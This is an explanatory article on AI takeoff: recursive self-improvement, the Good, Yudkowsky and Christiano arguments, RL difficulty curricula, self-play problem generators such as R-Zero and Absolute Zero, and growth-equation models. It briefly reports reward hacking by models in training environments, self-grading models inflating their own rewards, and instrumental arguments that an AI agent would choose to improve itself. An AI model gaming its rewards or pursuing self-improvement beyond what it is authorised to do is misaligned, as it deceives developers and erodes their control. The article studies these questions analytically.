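# AI takeoff in which harder intellectual work speeds up capability growth

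## What does it mean for an AI's growth to speed up with the demands on it?

An AI takeoff is the transition from artificial intelligence (AI) that is useful in research to AI that is far better than people at nearly all thinking. Researchers have argued for decades about how fast it would happen. One claim is that an AI system's capability grows faster as people give it harder intellectual work, because that work improves the system or its successors, which can then take on even harder work. The claim has no settled name. Most of the literature covers only the version in which the hard work is AI research itself, which it calls "recursive self-improvement" (AI helping to build better AI, which then helps more) or an "intelligence explosion".

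Demand can speed up an AI's growth by three routes. In the training route, a developer gives a system problems near the limit of its ability, scores the attempts, and adjusts the system to make good attempts more likely. In the revenue route, customers pay for difficult work and the developer spends the money on computing power for the next system. Difficulty matters in this route only through its effect on price, since a million easy requests can bring in as much money as a thousand expensive ones. In the research route, people use the system to improve AI, for example by finding better training methods or designing chips, and developers use the results to build a better successor.

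One company can run all three loops at once by selling a programming assistant, training the next version on hard programming tasks, and having the current version write the training code. It is then easy to attribute one loop's effects to another, and the loops have different limits. Selling the assistant is limited by the supply of money and chips, training on hard tasks by the supply of problems that someone can grade, and using the assistant to write training code by the discoveries still to be made.

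### What is growing

These systems are mostly large language models, programs that produce text, including computer code and instructions to other software. A model consists of a very large number of numerical weights, which training determines. The developer feeds the model large amounts of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights so that the model gradually gets better at predicting the next fragment. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the procedure strengthens whatever led to rewarded answers. Much recent progress has relied on rewards that a computer can check, according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper from the research institute Forethought, and performance may level off where no such check exists.

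Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, is separate from training it. Ordinary use does not change the model's weights. A very hard question may trigger a longer computation, but the model is no more capable afterwards. For hard questions to lead to a more capable model, someone has to use the problem, the money or the research result to make a new version.

All of this uses compute, or computing power. Training compute is used to create a model, inference compute to run it, and experiment compute to test research ideas. Better methods get more out of the same chips, so researchers also speak of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. A laboratory that buys four times as many chips and finds a training method twice as efficient has eight times the effective compute. *How quick and big would a software intelligence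 explosion be* estimates that effective compute in AI development grows roughly tenfold a year, or a thousandfold in three years.

Efficiency is the useful work an AI does per unit of compute on tasks it could already do. It rises when a model translates a contract as well as its predecessor with a tenth of the compute. Capability concerns which tasks an AI can do at all and how hard they are, so it rises when a model proves a theorem that no earlier model could. The two reinforce each other, since developers can run more AI reasoning when it takes less compute. However, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that many mathematical models of an "intelligence explosion" track only efficiency, so the explosion they describe is in the amount of AI labour.

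Another kind of change is a new paradigm, or basic way of building AI. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map the arguments about AI risk, counts three major paradigms so far: hand-coded knowledge, deep search and deep learning. It counts perhaps ten times as many decent-sized breakthroughs within them, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. These counts depend on how narrowly one defines a paradigm. Someone could reasonably treat large language models as a paradigm of their own within deep learning, and then a successor to them would count as a new paradigm even if it still used neural networks.

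### Growth and accelerating growth

Suppose that some measure of an AI's ability doubles every 6 months. After ten doublings, which take 60 months, the measure is 1,024 times higher. This growth is exponential, but it isn't speeding up in the sense that matters here, because each doubling takes as long as the one before, even though the line bends steeply upwards on an ordinary graph. Now suppose that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The first takes 6 months, the second 5.4 and the tenth about 2.3, so all ten take about 39 months. This growth is faster than exponential, and "acceleration" should mean growth like this, in which doubling times shrink.

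A one-off speed-up differs from acceleration. If the doubling time falls once, from 6 months to 3, and stays there, ten doublings take 30 months, much less than in the accelerating case. The accelerating case does not catch up until the seventeenth doubling, by which time the measure has risen more than a hundred-thousandfold. Over a few years, then, a one-off speed-up can produce more growth than acceleration. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a more extreme example, in which AI makes research ten times faster and the pace then holds. Each year would bring a decade of progress at the human rate, but the basic shape of the curve would not change.

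People disagree about which pattern AI has been following. The *Timelines Forecast* from AI 2027, a detailed scenario of AI development, gives two forecasters' probabilities for how AI's time horizon grows. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes 50% of the time. One forecaster gave 45% to faster-than-exponential growth and 45% to exponential growth, and the other gave 40% and 50%. These probabilities leave out any help from AI in the research.

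Whether growth counts as speeding up can also depend on the unit used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, so the same history is also exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Intelligence has no agreed unit, which is one reason so many of the formal models use efficiency instead.

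### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for the research route in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would be a better designer than any person and could design even better machines. "There would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", Good wrote, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

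The argument has two unstated steps. The first is why a machine that designs better than people could also design something better than itself. Presumably, the reason is that people managed to design this machine, so a better designer should be able to design a better one. The second is that the process repeats, with each machine designing a better designer than itself.

Good described only the research route, in which the explosion comes specifically from machine design. An ultraintelligent machine working on contract law or protein chemistry would be doing extremely difficult work, but Good's argument gives no reason to expect that work to speed up the growth of AI. It could still do so through the revenue route, if the machine's earnings bought more chips. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he declined to guess what principles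 its successors would devise.

Good's argument does not justify the word "unquestionably". Suppose the first machine adds 10 points to some measure of intelligence, its successor adds 5, the next 2.5, and so on. Every generation is better than its parent, as Good argued, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. An explosion requires the gains not to shrink like this as the machines improve. The philosopher David Chalmers called one form of this premise the "proportionality thesis": an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Good gave no evidence for any such premise. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but the error does not affect his argument about what would happen after such a machine was built.

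### Fast or gradual?

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky focused on the missing premise. He asked how much additional thinking an AI gets back when it invests its thinking in better algorithms or more hardware. He called this "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and compared it to a nuclear reactor, where the key number, k, is the average number of neutrons that each neutron goes on to produce. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows by itself if k is above 1.

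For a k below 1, one can argue that most interesting problems demand exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so an AI working on itself would soon gain almost nothing. A k slightly above 1 fits the record of the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades with many clever people reinvesting their discoveries. Yudkowsky argues for a much higher k because human evolution did not seem to need exponentially more selection to produce large gains in thinking, and because people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in faster neurons or bigger brains, while an AI could make equivalent improvements to itself. The evolutionary argument is suggestive at best, since the problems that are hard for blind selection may differ from those that are hard for deliberate engineering.

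The reactor also shows a difference that the words "fast" and "slow" tend to hide, between how much each turn of a loop returns and how long a turn takes. The first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006 and doubled every two minutes, because a small share of its neutrons emerged late. With the same k and no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

The economist Robin Hanson had already argued for the opposing view, that takeoff would be gradual, in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts, Hanson compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improved many technologies over decades and industrialisation did not happen at any single moment. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano made a stronger case for the gradual view. He argued that a slightly worse version of something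 is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will make it earlier, and that an AI slightly short of incredible would already transform the world. As a test of this view, he predicted that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

That is "slow" only by the standards of this debate, since world output now takes about 25 years to double. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose categories AI Impacts presents alongside Christiano's test, called a takeoff "slow" if it took decades or centuries, "moderate" if it took months or years, and "fast" if it took minutes to days. A takeoff can also be both smooth and quick. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with no jump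 along the way.

Yudkowsky answered Christiano that regulation could keep half-good AI out of the economy, so output figures would give no warning. He also argued that some inventions have no useful weaker version (the standard example is the atomic bomb), and that the step from chimpanzee to human, with a brain perhaps four times larger, brought language, mathematics and nuclear weapons, though an earlier step of similar size had brought little. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI companies select hard for usefulness and will pick up easy gains as they appear. This seems to answer the chimpanzee example well, but it does not rule out a late discovery that suddenly makes everything else work.

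Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed less about self-improvement than the labels suggest. Christiano accepted that AI which develops better AI leads to runaway growth, and objected only to the idea that this growth starts suddenly. In the reply that *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes, he expected AI that is merely "mediocre at self-improvement" to arrive before AI that excels at it. Developments since then support this. Researchers have used AI to find a faster way of multiplying matrices, to write code for new AI systems and to run experiments on them, though none of the AI they used could replace them. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* separates two questions, whether a self-feeding explosion happens and whether capability jumps at the outset for some other reason. Yudkowsky answers yes to both, Christiano yes to the explosion and no to the jump, and Hanson no to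 both.

### Partial help and self-sustaining growth

Good's machine surpassed everyone at everything before the loop began. Current writers place the start of the loop much earlier. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies "recursive self-improvement" to any case in which AI does some of the research, from a small part to all of it, even if the gains soon run out. A company can therefore truthfully report recursive self-improvement while people still do most of the work. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has reproduced a public statement according to which the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". That belief is about full or nearly full automation, and evidence that AI helps with part of the research supports it only indirectly.

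Suppose research is a sequence of steps, and AI instantly does the ones that used to take nine tenths of the time, while people do the rest at their old pace. Research then runs ten times faster, and it stays at that speed until AI takes over some of the remaining steps, however good it gets at its own. Forecasts are sensitive to how much AI speeds up research during this period of partial automation. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, in large part because it estimated a smaller speed-up from AI before that point.

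Full automation removes the human bottleneck but does not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration. That requires each improvement to make the next one come sooner, even though the easiest discoveries are made first. If this happens without more computing hardware or more human researchers, the result is a software intelligence explosion, in which better methods let the same chips do more AI research, which finds better methods. If the difficulty of finding new discoveries grows faster than the AI researchers improve, the same loop produces a burst of progress that then slows.

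Acceleration can also be real but temporary. In one trajectory that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers plausible, capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. The growth rate then rises as AI takes over more of the work and each round of improvement gets shorter. Once the rounds can get no shorter, growth becomes exponential again, now at machine speed, until it nears some ceiling and levels off. Someone measuring progress while the growth rate was rising would see each doubling take less time than the last, as in the 39-month example, but could not tell from those measurements alone how long this would continue.

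## How can harder problems make a system improve faster?

In the training route, how much a model gains from a problem depends on how hard the problem is for that model. It learns nothing from problems it always solves or never solves.

### Learning at the edge of ability

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training procedure, the model makes a group of attempts at a problem, say eight, and an automatic checker scores each one 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each attempt's "advantage" is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The advantage sets how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that attempt. If two of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is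 zero and the attempts do not change the model.

A problem is therefore useful only when some attempts at it succeed and others fail. If the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing both outcomes in n attempts is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of mixed results in 8 attempts | Chance of mixed results in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
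| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 8% | 47% |

*DRIFT* (2026), which proposes a way of sorting problems by difficulty, treats success rates from 20% to 80% as the useful range, because at least 83.2% of groups of attempts in that range include both successes and failures. A developer can get some use out of harder problems by running more attempts at each, but this soon becomes expensive. At a success rate of 0.1%, a group of 64 attempts contains no successes 94% of the time.

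How strongly a problem pushes the model also depends on its difficulty. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) gives the total size of the advantages in a group of G attempts as 2G√(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. This is largest at a success rate of 50% and about a fifth as large at 1%. In the mathematical model of training in *Rate or Fate* (2026), the decline is much steeper because the speed of learning is proportional to (p(1 − p)) to the power 3/2. By that formula, the model learns about 127 times more slowly from a problem at 1% than from one at 50%. If the checker makes mistakes, the best success rate can shift away from 50%, but it stays in the middle range. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) notes that the usual arguments for 50% are not proofs, and relies instead on an experiment that tried different targets.

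Developers use a rough form of the principle. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which describes training NVIDIA's Nemotron model for olympiad mathematics, kept only the 9,597 problems that the model solved in one, two or three of four attempts.

Any such selection goes out of date, because a problem the model solves 50% of the time today may be one it solves 95% of the time after some training. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) found that most advantages shrank towards zero as accuracy rose, which slowed further learning. Supplying harder problems as the model improves prevents this slowdown, but at most it keeps the model near the success rate at which it learns fastest. Problems harder than that would slow learning again.

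### Systems that set their own problems

Since 2025, several research groups have tried to have the model generate the harder problems. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one language model both writes programming puzzles and solves them. Each puzzle involves a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out one of the three from the other two. A Python interpreter runs the program to check the answers. The model's reward for writing a puzzle is 0 if it always or never solves that puzzle, and otherwise 1 minus its success rate. The reward is highest for puzzles that the model only rarely solves, so it favors harder puzzles than the 50% rule would.

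Although the method used no human-written problems for training, it raised average mathematics scores by 10.9 points for a model with 7 billion weights and by 15.2 points for a version specialised in code. Overall gains also grew with model size. Code models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. This hints at acceleration, since the more capable models gained more from the same procedure. But these were three separate models that people had built at different sizes, so the results don't show that one model gains more in its tenth round of training than in its first.

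Most questions can't be settled by running code, so *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does without an interpreter. It starts with two copies of a model. The Challenger writes mathematics problems, and the Solver answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer counts as correct. The Challenger's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½| minus a penalty for repetition, where p is the share of answers that match the most common one. Three rounds of training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score by 6.5 points, 5.5 of them in the first round, but a fourth round lowered it by 2.6 points. A 0.6-billion-parameter model scored highest after the first round.

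The Challenger learned to write harder problems. The Solver from the first round got 59% of the first round's problems right but only 47% of the third round's, as judged by the language model GPT-4o. As the problems got harder over these rounds, the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%, so training rewarded wrong answers more often.

*Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the problems had no proper answer, for example because a condition was missing. The share of valid problems fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero's filter, which keeps problems on which the Solver's answers are moderately split, made this worse, and only 27.6% of the problems that passed it were valid. This is probably because invalid problems split the answers just as hard ones do, and the filter measures only disagreement. To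 test whether this mattered, Li and colleagues trained one model on 1,273 problems, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set with those 507 repaired. The model trained on the repaired set had a final score of 49.9, compared with 46.5 for the other. The Challenger had also become repetitive, with three types of problem making up 59.5% of a sample from the fifth round.

Their own system, R-Quest, first trains the Solver to reject invalid problems and then penalises the problem-writer for invalid or repeated ones. It needed a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to label the starting examples of valid and invalid problems. R-Quest avoided R-Zero's collapse. After ten rounds it scored 5.75 points above the original model, while R-Zero scored 11.57 points below it. But R-Quest's growth slowed sharply, since its best score in the first five rounds was already 5.47 points above the original and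 the next five added only about 0.3.

Similar systems also level off. *EvoCoT* (2025) found little further gain after one or two rounds. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), where models set themselves questions that they must answer with a search engine, performance first peaked within about 50 training steps, and later gains were small. A possible explanation, from *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), is that once a model has learned what it can from its own material, further training amounts to imitating itself.

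If so, new information from outside should restart the growth, and there is some evidence that it does. *RemoteZero* (2026), on reasoning about geographical images, reports a plateau by the sixth round on a fixed set of queries. When the experimenters doubled the accumulated data each time, the gains continued. This is encouraging for anyone with a growing supply of data, but a loop that needs twice as much data for each further step may not accelerate. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026), on the same problem, compares several systems, including two that bring in outside material: R-Few, which adds a small pool of human-labelled examples, and SPICE, which bases its questions on retrieved documents.

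Other successors rely on better checks. *ANCORA* (Yang, 2026) uses software that verifies whether a program meets its specification. Training on a benchmark's own tasks raised the success rate on that benchmark from 26.6% to 81.5%, but the problem-writer still collapsed without measures to stabilise it. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) addresses long tasks, in which a model may fail every attempt and so learn nothing. Its problem-writer interacts with the software before setting a task, and the training also uses subtasks. Together these raised the score on one measure from 4.8 to 42.9.

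### Training on the problem at hand

Ordinary use leaves a model's weights unchanged, but some systems train while they work on a problem. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. If a problem is too hard for AlphaProof, a language model generates many variants, such as simplifications and generalisations, and AlphaProof trains on those before returning to the original. Learning from the variants prepares it for a problem from which it could at first learn nothing.

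On past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), excluding geometry, AlphaProof solved 43.7% by search alone, using one TPU (Google's AI chip) for 12 hours per problem. It solved 53.9% with 50 TPU-days of training per problem, and 58.3% with 500. On problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, it solved 39.4%, 45.5% and 56.1% with the same three budgets. Ten times as much training added 4.4 percentage points on the IMO problems and 10.6 on the Putnam problems. At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition, after two to three days of this training on each. The two it didn't solve were both in combinatorics.

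*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to open problems, where nobody knows the best answer. Its method, TTT-Discover, trains an openly available language model on a single problem for 50 steps, with 512 attempts per step, for about $500. Each attempt gets a numerical score, such as a program's running time. The training strongly favours the best attempts, because one excellent solution matters more here than a good average. Later attempts build on earlier solutions.

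The method improved the best known upper bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem, a question in number theory from 1955, from 0.380924 to 0.380876. The gain is small in absolute terms but 16 times larger than the previous one, also made by AI. The method also produced a routine for graphics chips that took 2,198 microseconds on one type of chip, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry in a competition. But it fell slightly short of the record on another mathematical inequality, and its results on a second chip routine were no better than the best human's.

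Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested which parts of the method mattered, using the chip routine. Without any training, 25,600 separate attempts produced a best time of 5,352 microseconds. Building on earlier solutions without training cut this to 2,061, while training without building on them barely helped, at 5,274. Doing both cut it to 1,203. Training therefore helped a lot, but only when combined with an archive of past solutions. A later method, *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), reduces the computation needed for learning by training only a small model that suggests strategies and leaving the larger model that writes the solutions unchanged.

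In these cases, working on a hard problem makes the system better at that problem. TTT-Discover's user needs only the solution, and the method does not aim to make the model better in general. For the gains to accumulate, a developer would have to use the solutions to train the next general model, or the solution would have to be useful for building AI, as a faster chip routine can be. In the second case, the loop runs through the research route instead of the training route.

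### The trade in training environments

AI companies now buy hard problems in bulk as part of training environments, which are simulated settings where a model acts and a grader scores the result. One example is a copy of a spreadsheet program with the task of summarising revenue by region. For a newsletter published by the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this business around the start of 2026. Most said a task cost $200 to $2,000. A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack could cost around $300,000. Contracts were often worth six or seven figures a quarter, and Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year.

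The buyers' requirements match the theory. Several interviewees wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One person would include some tasks that the model cannot yet solve, since these may become learnable later, and would discard tasks once it succeeds on about 70% of attempts. A task that the model never solves is risky for a buyer because it may be impossible.

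Part of the demand for harder problems comes from users. According to Barber and Denain, companies such as Cursor, which makes a programming tool, can build training tasks from their users' data. A customer's difficult work can therefore help improve the next model, separately from the money the customer pays. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, January 2026) reported that laboratories were concentrating on scaling up the computing power for reinforcement learning, and credited this scaling with major gains in capability. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of about $2,400 of compute per task, so training on a bad task can waste more money than the task cost to buy.

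Good tasks are hard to produce in quantity. The interviewees' main worry was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by finding the corrected code in a later version of the same project. Preventing this takes many revisions to the grader. One founder called maintaining quality at scale the biggest bottleneck, and said finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work.

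AI already does some of the work of producing problems. AlphaProof's developers used a language model to turn about one million mathematics problems in ordinary language into roughly 80 million formal ones. Even a mistranslated problem was usable, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the resulting formal statement. Language models also grade answers. In the Nemotron project, another company's model judged which proofs were correct. Outside mathematics, the results are less impressive. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that people have AI write copies of websites with little supervision, and that the copies are too buggy to be useful.

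Better models should write better problems and graders, which would help train still better models. This seems the most plausible source of acceleration within the training route. So far, the evidence shows that AI can multiply the supply of problems where an exact checker exists. The evidence is much weaker for tasks where people must judge the quality of each problem.

### Improving first and working later

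A separate argument starts from an AI's own choices. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an AI pursuing almost any goal would have reason to improve itself, because a better system is more likely to reach the goal. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom similarly counted cognitive enhancement among the aims useful for a wide range of final goals. This argument applies to AI agents that can plan and alter themselves, and it does not depend on training problems near the limit of the agent's ability.

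A simple calculation shows why a harder goal gives such an agent more reason to improve first. Suppose a job consists of W units of work and the agent does A units a day, so that it needs W/A days. It could instead spend T days doubling its speed and then do the job in W/(2A) days. Improving first is quicker if

T + W/(2A) < W/A, which means W > 2AT.

The same test applies after each doubling, using the agent's new speed. The second doubling is worthwhile if W exceeds 4AT, the third if it exceeds 8AT, and the nth if it exceeds 2ⁿAT. The number of worthwhile doublings is therefore about log₂(W/(AT)), rounded down.

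An agent that does one unit of work a day and needs 10 days for each doubling of its speed should start a 15-unit job at once. For 100 units, it should double its speed three times, which takes 30 days, and then finish the work in another 12.5. For 1,000 units, it should double its speed six times and will finish after about 76 days instead of 1,000. A job ten times larger justifies only three or four more doublings, because the number of worthwhile doublings grows with the logarithm of the work.

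In this example, the agent's speed doubles every 10 days whatever the job. A bigger job makes the growth last longer but does not shorten the doubling time. If each doubling took longer than the one before, fewer doublings would be worthwhile.

W measures the amount of work, which isn't quite the same as its difficulty. An agent may be unable to do a job at its present capability, however long it works. Improvement is then the only way to get the job done, so the calculation underestimates the incentive to improve. It overestimates the incentive when a deadline is near, or when more copies of the agent can be run, which may be a more efficient way to speed up the work.

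Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, objects that the agent has reason to fear the result. People hesitate to build AI more capable than themselves because they can't ensure it will share their goals, and an AI building an improved system would have the same problem. The calculation above ignores this problem by assuming that the improved agent will still do the job. Suppose each doubling carries a 5% risk that it won't. Over six doublings, the risk compounds to about 26%. An agent might well refuse that risk, even if taking it meant finishing in 76 days instead of 1,000. Goals that justify more self-improvement therefore also expose the agent to more risk. Salib's objection is weaker for an agent that can make small changes to itself and test each one, or that cares little about keeping its present goals.

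At present, developers rather than models usually decide when to train a successor. They face much the same calculation, because a company that expects to need a lot of difficult work from its AI has more reason to use computing power to improve it first. Salib's objection also applies to developers, because they may lose control of what they build.

### Steady growth or acceleration?

*Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) asks whether the feedback is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, not which loops deserve the name "recursive self-improvement". The training route does have feedback, because a stronger model can write harder problems, and in *Absolute Zero* the larger models gained more from them. Training also makes a model more efficient. The final version of AlphaProof solved about 30% of past IMO problems with 300 steps of search, which earlier versions could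 not do with far more. When each attempt takes less compute, a developer can work through more problems on the same chips.

However, none of the published loops shows gains growing from round to round. R-Zero's gains were 5.5, 0.4 and 0.6 points before the decline, and R-Quest gained almost nothing in its second five rounds. This is only moderate evidence against acceleration. The models were small, and a test score cannot exceed 100%, so even a system whose ability was accelerating would eventually show smaller gains on a fixed test. The largest companies may also have better unpublished methods.

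These loops also leave the learning procedure unchanged, which is a further reason for doubt. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes systems that get better within a fixed method from systems that get better at improving, and puts nearly all current systems in the first group. Absolute Zero is arguably a partial exception, since the model learns to write better problems for itself, but people designed the reward and the update rule, and neither changes. The paper also reports that most loops level off quickly and that the more successful ones depend on outside tests.

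Automatic checking therefore limits how far training on harder problems can go. A proof checker stays reliable as theorems get harder, which is why mathematics suits this kind of training so well, but R-Zero showed that a majority vote becomes less reliable as problems get harder. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) found that a model grading its own work becomes too generous and inflates its rewards unless the developer adds safeguards. Tests of computer code fall somewhere in between. They can show that a program runs correctly on certain inputs, but as one researcher told Barber and Denain, some programs that pass the same tests may be much better designed than others.

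Even an exact check may measure the wrong thing. TTT-Discover found a better way to remove noise from data on individual cells, according to a standard benchmark, but a biologist who reviewed the result warned that a higher score may not lead to new biological insight. TTT-Discover also does not yet work where an answer is simply right or wrong, because it needs a score that can improve gradually. Hubert and colleagues see a similar limit for AlphaProof, which solves problems within a fixed library of mathematical concepts. Research mathematics also requires new concepts and a sense of which questions are interesting, and they leave open how a system could learn that.

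## When does self-improvement speed up, and when does it die away?

The research route accelerates only if AIs get better at research faster than new discoveries get harder to find. Economists built the standard model of this process to explain economic growth, and people who study AI have borrowed it and tried to estimate its parameters.

### The growth equation

Let A be an AI's efficiency, the useful work it does per unit of compute. The simplest model in which the speed of improvement depends on the level already reached is

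dA/dt = kA^q

Here dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, k is a constant that sets the overall pace, and q, the growth exponent, determines how strongly the speed responds to A. Doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^q.

Going from 2 to 4 is twice as far as going from 1 to 2, so at a constant speed the second doubling takes twice as long as the first. The two doublings take equally long if the speed also doubles, which happens when q = 1. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1−q) times as long as the one before.

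| Growth exponent q | Speed after A doubles | Time for the next doubling | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 2 times as long | straight line |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as fast | 1.41 times as long | square of time |
| 1 | 2 times as fast | the same | exponential |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times as fast | 0.71 times as long | faster than exponential |

When q is below 1, growth "dies away" only in the sense that the percentage growth rate falls towards zero, but A keeps rising and eventually passes any level. No value of q produces a ceiling like the one in the earlier example, where the total gain never reached 20 points. A ceiling requires an extra term that holds growth back as A gets large. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the textbook case, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, in which A grows almost exponentially at first and then levels off at K.

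When q is above 1, doubling times shrink fast enough that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. The model then reaches infinity on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Hardly anyone expects a real system to follow the curve that far, but the curve could still describe a long period of growth before the system reaches some limit.

### Where the exponent comes from

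The growth equation leaves q unexplained. A model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 breaks it into parts that researchers can try to measure:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In Jones's model, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is their basic productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for what economists call "stepping on toes", where some researchers try the same ideas or wait for each other. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.52 times as fast, and having ten times as many makes it about four times as fast.

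The exponent β (beta) represents ideas getting harder to find, or "fishing out". Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δL^λ/A^β. Each time A doubles, a further 1% gain becomes 2^β times as hard, which is 1.41 times at β = 0.5 and 1.68 times at β = 0.75. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data.

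With a fixed number of human researchers, growth in this model always slows down, because A^β rises and nothing offsets it. Steady growth needs a growing workforce. Jones argued that the workforce had grown because technology allowed the population to grow.

AI can supply the workforce more directly. If C is the compute available for running AI researchers, the amount of AI research labour is

L = CA

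Doubling the efficiency of the AI lets the same chips do twice as much research. Putting CA in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays fixed, δC^λ is a constant, and this reduces to the growth equation with q = 1 + λ − β. The growth rate rises when λ is greater than β, because each doubling of efficiency makes research 2^λ times as fast and the remaining problems 2^β times as hard.

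Researchers usually state this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. The ratio is above 1 exactly when q is above 1, because both conditions mean that λ is greater than β.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) illustrates the ratio r with a system that has accumulated 200 units of input and produces 20 units of output. It reinvests a tenth of the output, so its inputs grow by 1%. When the inputs reach 400, an output of 40 would keep growth at 1%. If output has risen to 80, the system reinvests 8 units and its inputs grow by 2%. In that case, output has doubled twice while inputs doubled once, so r is 2.

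The literature uses r for both quantities. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, r is the exponent 1 + λ − β, called q here. In most work that estimates returns from data, r is the ratio λ/β. Both equal 1 when λ = β, but they generally differ otherwise. In Jones's model, λ is at most 1 and β is above 0, so the exponent must be below 2, while the ratio can be any positive number. Someone who used a published ratio of 3.5 as the exponent would predict a much faster explosion than the model allows.

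Setting L = CA also assumes that AI does all the research, that more AI workers can substitute for better ones, and that research needs no extra compute for experiments. Each assumption is open to dispute, and relaxing the last one can change whether self-improvement speeds up or dies away.

### Two worked cases

Suppose λ is 0.6, β is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 6 months. Then r is 1.2 and q is 1.1. Each doubling makes research 1.52 times as fast and the problems 1.41 times as hard, so the growth rate rises by about 7% and the next doubling takes about 7% less time. The second doubling takes 5.6 months and the tenth takes 3.2. The first ten take 45 months in total, compared with 60 at a constant pace.

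The doubling times add up to about 15 times the first one, so the model blows up after about seven and a half years. The first ten doublings take half of that time, the next ten take half of what remains, and so on. For the first few years, this growth would be hard to distinguish from ordinary exponential growth, especially with noisy data.

If β is 0.75 and everything else stays the same, r is 0.8 and q is 0.85. The problems get harder faster than the AI researchers speed up, so each doubling takes about 11% longer than the last. The second takes 6.7 months and the tenth takes 15.3. The first ten doublings take 100 months in total, a little over eight years.

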